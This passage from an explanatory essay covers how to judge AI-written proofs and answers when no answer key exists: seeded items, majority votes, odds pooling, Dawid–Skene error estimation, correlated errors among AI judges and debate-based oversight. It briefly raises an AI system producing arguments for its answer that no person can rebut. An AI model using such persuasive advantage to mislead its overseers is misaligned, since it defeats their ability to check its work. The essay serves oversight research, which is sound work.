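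Easier benchmarks have errors too. A 2024 audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain an error and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined.

Errors in the answer key make good judges look less accurate than they are. Suppose a judge marks AI answers right or wrong and is correct 90% of the time, but the key has the wrong label for 18% of the answers. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge will agree with the key only 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 76% of the time. If 29% of the labels are wrong, agreement falls to 67%. When a strong judge disagrees with the key, organisers should check the key before counting an error. They should also check a sample of the cases where the judge and the key agree, because both may have made the same mistake, and checking only disagreements can only raise the judge's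 measured accuracy.

### From seeded items to unsolved problems

Organisers usually measure judges on seeded items to learn how far to trust them on everything else. That depends on how well the error rates carry over.

The mix of cases can greatly change how often judges are right. Elmore's team deliberately included many difficult biopsies in its test. In 2016 the team recalculated the same pathologists' results for the mix of biopsies that American women actually have, most of which are benign, and estimated that the expert panel would confirm about 92% of diagnoses, up from 75% in the test. Organisers who report a separate error rate for each level of difficulty, rather than a single average, let others make this kind of correction.

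People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped X-rays of known breast cancers into a screening clinic's ordinary work, where cancer is very uncommon. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, but only 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers. Similarly, a referee who knows that half the proofs in a test are flawed will probably search harder than one who reads the work of a system that is nearly always right. If organisers want a realistic false-pass rate, they should mix seeded items into real work at about the rate at which real errors occur. But if one proof in fifty is flawed, a judge has to read about a thousand to meet twenty flawed ones.

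Another bias arises because organisers often seed tests with proofs whose errors somebody has already found, and these tend to be the easier errors to catch. Suppose that out of 100 flawed proofs, 60 have plain errors that a referee catches 90% of the time, and 40 have subtle ones that a referee catches 20% of the time. One round of refereeing would expose 54 of the plain errors and eight of the subtle ones, a true detection rate of 62%. If these 62 proofs become the seeded items, new referees will catch about 81% of the errors. The organiser would conclude that referees miss about 19% of flawed proofs, when the real figure is 38%. Planting errors by hand avoids this bias, but some planted errors, such as a reversed inequality, may be too easy to find.

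This evidence suggests that detection rates on seeded items are more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often judges catch errors in new work. On an unsolved problem, the judge has no known solution to compare the argument with, and there may be no specialist who knows the method. The gap between specialists and outsiders on GPQA suggests how much accuracy could fall without that expertise. The AI system may also produce a better argument for its answer than any person could make against it, which leaves the judge like someone with a one-sided adviser.

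Researchers could now test this directly in mathematics. Referees could record their verdicts and confidence on new AI-written proofs, and AI agents could then try to formalise the same proofs. The sample would include proofs whether or not a person had found an error in them. A successful formalisation would need to follow the original argument closely, which the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture did not. If an attempt failed, the organisers would still need to find the faulty step, since the agents might have given up on a correct proof. But researchers would learn more about refereeing on unsolved problems from even a few hundred proofs judged in this order than from any of the experiments so far.

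## Combining several judges' verdicts without an answer key

For new work there is no answer key, so organisers usually ask several judges and combine their verdicts. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. Five such judges raise this to 94.2%, and nine to 98.0%.

### What Condorcet assumed

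In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists his assumptions: the group chooses between two options by majority vote, and the judges are competent and independent. Judges are competent if each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. They are independent if, whatever the truth is, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

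Judges may not be competent in this sense when an error is hard to spot. The *BMJ*'s reviewers reported only about three in ten of the planted major errors. If three referees each have a 30% chance of noticing a fatal error, a majority will notice it only 21.6% of the time, which is worse than asking one referee, but at least one will notice it 65.7% of the time. This is another reason not to let a majority outvote a confirmed fatal error.

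A good overall record can hide this weakness. If three-quarters of the proofs are correct, a referee who accepts 97% of the correct ones but catches only 30% of the flawed ones is right about 80% of the time.

Independence is even harder to achieve. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between independence and competence, partly because the training that makes judges competent also gives them common blind spots. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors all rely on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

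### Multiplying the odds

A majority vote ignores how sure the judges are. We can use their confidence by first converting each report into a probability that the output is correct, so that a fail at 80% confidence becomes 20%, and then converting the probabilities into odds.

Let O be the odds that a proof is correct before anyone reads it, and let L₁ and L₂ be the likelihood ratios of the two judges' evidence. If each judge has allowed for the base rate, they report odds of O₁ = O × L₁ and O₂ = O × L₂. If their evidence is independent given the truth, the likelihood ratios multiply:

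combined odds = O × L₁ × L₂ = (O₁ × O₂) / O.

The division is necessary because both reports already include the base rate, which should count only once. With n judges, the combined odds are the product of the judges' odds divided by Oⁿ⁻¹. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) credits this rule to a 1982 paper by Bordley.

If half of all proofs are correct, O is 1 and the division changes nothing. If two independent judges then each report 80% (odds of 4), the combined odds are 16, or 94%. If both judges instead rely on exactly the same evidence, the second report adds no information and the combined probability is still 80%.

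Forgetting the correction can cause large errors when the base rate is not 50%. If one proof in ten is correct, O is 1/9. Two judges who each report 50% have both found substantial evidence for the proof, since they started at 10%. Multiplying their odds without the correction gives 50%, but the correct probability is 90%. The correction can also lower the result. If nine proofs in ten are correct and two judges each report 80%, both have found evidence against the proof, and the combined probability is 64%.

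Most pairs of judges share some of their evidence but not all of it. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) describes a family of rules that average the judges' log-odds and multiply the average by a factor. For two judges and an even prior, the right factor is 1 if they share all their evidence and 2 if they share none. An intermediate factor of 1.5 turns two reports of 80% into 89%. A factor of 1 is also right for two judges who share no evidence but each report twice the log-odds that their evidence supports, so the right factor depends on overconfidence as well as overlap. Organisers could estimate it from seeded items, whose answers they already know.

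Different rules for combining judges' probabilities can lead to the same verdict. If one judge reports 30% and another 80%, averaging the probabilities gives 55%, averaging the log-odds gives 57% and multiplying the odds gives 63%. All three results pass at a threshold of 50%. If the organiser requires 60% because a false pass would be harmful, only multiplying the odds gives a pass.

No rule for combining verdicts can recover information that the judges left out of their numbers. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, two people must decide whether two parts match, but each sees only one part. Neither can tell alone, so both report 50%, though they could settle the question by comparing what they saw. Similarly, one referee may read a lemma about finite graphs while another reads the section that applies it to infinite ones. Each section may look fine on its own, and the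 referees would find the error only by talking to each other.

### When sharing confidence helps a pair

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested whether pairs of people can combine their confidence by talking. Each pair saw two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one display had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person first decided alone which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, or how steeply their choices improved as the contrast difference grew.

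In the first experiment, the 15 pairs had fairly similar sensitivities, and on average the pairs did better than their better member. The results fitted a model in which people share only their confidence:

sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

Two equally good observers should therefore gain about 41%. But if the weaker one has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair should do worse than the stronger one alone. If the weaker one has a fifth of the stronger one's sensitivity, the predicted loss is 15%.

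In the second experiment, the researchers added visual noise to one person's display on some trials. Pairs with unequal noise showed no reliable benefit, and most of those below the 40% limit did worse than their better member. The participants did not know about the noise, so they had no reason to discount the weaker person's confidence. An organiser with a record of each judge's accuracy can give less weight to the confidence of weaker judges.

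Two further experiments separated the effects of discussion and feedback. In one, pairs who could share only their choices did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after each trial. In the other, pairs who could talk still benefited, even though they never learned the right answers. This is encouraging for judges without an answer key, although spotting a faint patch is very different from checking a proof.

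Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, obtained a similar benefit without having the pair members discuss the question, by taking the answer of the more confident one. But on questions that most people got wrong, this method did worse than the better individual. Koriat attributes this to confidence following what most people would answer rather than what is true. If a proof contains a common misconception, the most confident referee may therefore be the worst one to follow.

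### Estimating error rates without a key

With enough verdicts, organisers can estimate how accurate each judge is without knowing any of the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, originally for use with medical records. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery.

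The method has four steps:

1. Guess the true verdicts, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the base rate and each judge's false-pass and false-fail rates.
3. Use these rates to work out the probability that each output is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Here is an invented example with three judges and 200 proofs. The last three columns give the estimated chance that a proof with each pattern of verdicts is correct.

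| A | B | C | Proofs | First guess | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 47 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| pass | pass | fail | 21 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| pass | fail | pass | 21 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| fail | pass | pass | 11 | 100% | 64% | 22% |
| pass | fail | fail | 11 | 0% | 36% | 78% |
| fail | pass | fail | 21 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| fail | fail | pass | 21 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
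| fail | fail | fail | 47 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The majority passed 100 proofs and failed 100, so the first estimate of the base rate is 50%. Judge A failed 11 of the proofs that the majority passed and passed 11 that the majority failed, so A's false-fail and false-pass rates are both 11%. For B and C, both rates are 21%.

A alone failed 11 of the proofs. If such a proof is correct, A made a false fail and the others were right, which has probability 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.034. If it is flawed, A was right and the others both made a false pass, which has probability 0.5 × 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.020. The chance that it is correct is 0.034/(0.034 + 0.020), or about 64%.

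The next two rounds lower this to 54% and then 50%, and after further rounds of the procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", it settles at 22%. By then A's estimated error rates have fallen to 5% and those of B and C have risen to 30%, so A's verdict outweighs the other two combined.

### Why it works, and when it doesn't

The method can estimate accuracy because good judges agree with one another more often than poor ones do. In the example, A agrees with B on 68% of proofs and disagrees on 32%, a difference of 0.36. The difference for A and C is also 0.36, but for B and C it is only 0.16. If two judges with accuracies a and b err independently, and each makes false passes and false fails at the same rate, this difference equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1). Multiplying the two differences that involve A and dividing by the third gives

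(2a − 1)² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81,

so A is right 95% of the time. B and C are each right 70% of the time. The solution in which all three judges are usually wrong fits the verdicts equally well, so someone has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

Estimating judges' error rates without an answer key generally requires at least three judges. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain that with three judges there are seven unknowns: the base rate and two error rates for each judge. The three judges' verdicts can form eight patterns, which provide seven independent counts once the total is fixed. Two judges provide only three counts for five unknowns.

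Walter and Irwig applied the method to three experienced readers who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening around the lungs. They estimated that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases. Treating the majority verdict as the truth gave lower estimates of 15%, 25% and 16%. The method's estimates were uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points, partly because only about 5% of the workers had the condition. The second reader seemed to be the worst, but Walter and Irwig note that this may only be because the first and third made the same mistakes.

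Such shared mistakes can badly distort the method's estimates. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. A errs independently, but B and C learned from the same teacher and always give the same verdict. A agrees with each of them 68% of the time. The calculation above then gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C but only 68% for A, even though all three are equally accurate. The method underestimates the error rates of judges who err together and overestimates those of independent ones, a bias Torrance (1994) also describes in medical testing.

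Organisers cannot detect correlated errors from three judges' verdicts, because the model can fit those verdicts whether or not the errors are independent. With four judges, there are 15 counts from which to estimate nine unknowns, so organisers can test the fit, although Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss real correlations. Some later versions of the method add terms for correlated errors. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) allows for some items being harder than others, which is one reason judges make errors on the same items.

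Even the simple version is usually better than assuming the senior judge is always right. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* supports this with simulations of medical tests, in which wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel whose members make the same mistakes is worth fewer votes than it has members. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, a common estimate of the number of independent votes is

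effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. A tenth model with the same correlation would add only 0.03 of a vote, and no number of such models could reach 2.6.

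The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, whereas Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The Dawid–Skene method did slightly worse than a majority vote, at 70.7%.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on a separate test with fixed answers, the models together were worth only 2.0 independent votes. Kohli also estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. That comparison favours people, because the majority human label counted as the correct answer and the simulated human panels drew labels at random instead of tracking real individuals. The models include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the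 numbers may differ for current models.

It is unclear how much organisers gain by using models from different companies. In Kohli's study, errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than across families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helped more than adding a new prompt, but the 21 judges together were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

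### Errors that more votes cannot remove

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute separates random from systematic human error in AI debates. Asking a question repeatedly removes only random error. If people are consistently wrong about a question, the organiser has to find a different question that leads to the same conclusion. Systematic error leaves a serious gap in the theory of debate because, as Zhang and colleagues note, formal analyses treat human judgements as defining what is correct.

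Irving proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, though no one needs to know which ones. In a debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human's answers on a share ε of questions. In theory, if both debaters are unlimited in ability, Alice wins only if her argument survives every such set of errors. An argument that depends on one human judgement would probably fail, while one with several separate lines of support might survive.

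The value of ε depends on which questions it covers. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer a debate towards those questions. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with. Irving replied that, in some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time could produce better answers for comparison. Those answers would help with mistakes due to haste or inexperience, but not with an error that the whole field shares.

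### The surprisingly popular verdict

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is more popular than the judges predict. This can help when a minority of judges know better. As in the truth serum, each judge gives a verdict and predicts how the others will vote. In the earlier example, "fail" would win with 40% of the votes because the referees had predicted only 20%.

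This method works on a single question and needs no record of earlier verdicts, unlike the Dawid–Skene method. MIT News reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote, across tests that included US state capitals, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices.

The method relies on better-informed people knowing that others will get the answer wrong. Prelec warns in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities can be badly mistaken. Like the truth serum, the method doesn't help if every judge misses the flaw. For a proof, asking the minority to point to the false step is more useful than counting predictions.

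### Different methods instead of more judges

The best protection against shared errors is to use judges who look for errors in different ways. Suppose a fifth of flawed proofs contain an error that referees with a certain training never notice, and each referee independently catches 80% of the other flawed proofs. If one confirmed error is enough to fail a proof, three referees catch 79.4% of flawed proofs, and adding more referees with the same training can't raise this above 80%. One of these referees and a colleague who tests the lemmas on small cases would together catch 82%, if the colleague catches half of all flawed proofs independently of what the referee notices.

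*A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess* (2026), an essay by a specialist in finding bugs across independent versions of the same software, similarly recommends a human tiebreaker for automatic checks because people are "differently wrong", though not necessarily more accurate. For a prose proof, one judge could read every line, a second could look for counterexamples and a third could try to formalise the hardest step. For professional advice, one judge could work out an answer from the client's documents before seeing the advice.

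Adding a judge who uses a different method may not improve the combined verdict if that judge is inaccurate. In Kohli's study of nine models, removing any one of six particular models would have made the majority more accurate, and in Bahrami and colleagues' study, some pairs performed worse because of their weaker observer. Organisers should test each method on seeded items and give less weight to those that do badly.

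### What to publish

Organisers should publish each judge's verdict and confidence alongside the pooled result. A pooled figure of 80% could mean that two judges with the same evidence both reported 80%. With an even prior, it could also mean that two independent judges reported 95% and 17%, and that one of them probably saw something the other missed. A reader who sees only the pooled figure cannot tell which results need another look.

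With individual verdicts, other people can also apply a different pooling rule, estimate the judges' error rates or check whether the judges make the same mistakes. They can't do any of this with only an average or a single figure such as kappa. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue for publishing each label's level of certainty as well. They used the Dawid–Skene model to combine crowd workers' judgements about the meanings of words in sentences. Most of the resulting labels had high certainty, even for words on which agreement among trained annotators had been low.

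The published record should identify each judge by a code that stays the same across outputs, so that readers can follow one judge's verdicts without learning who the judge is. It should also state the base rate each judge assumed, the method and evidence they used, and whether they gave their verdict before or after talking to the other judges. Readers need the base rate to multiply the judges' odds correctly and the other details to assess how independent the verdicts were.
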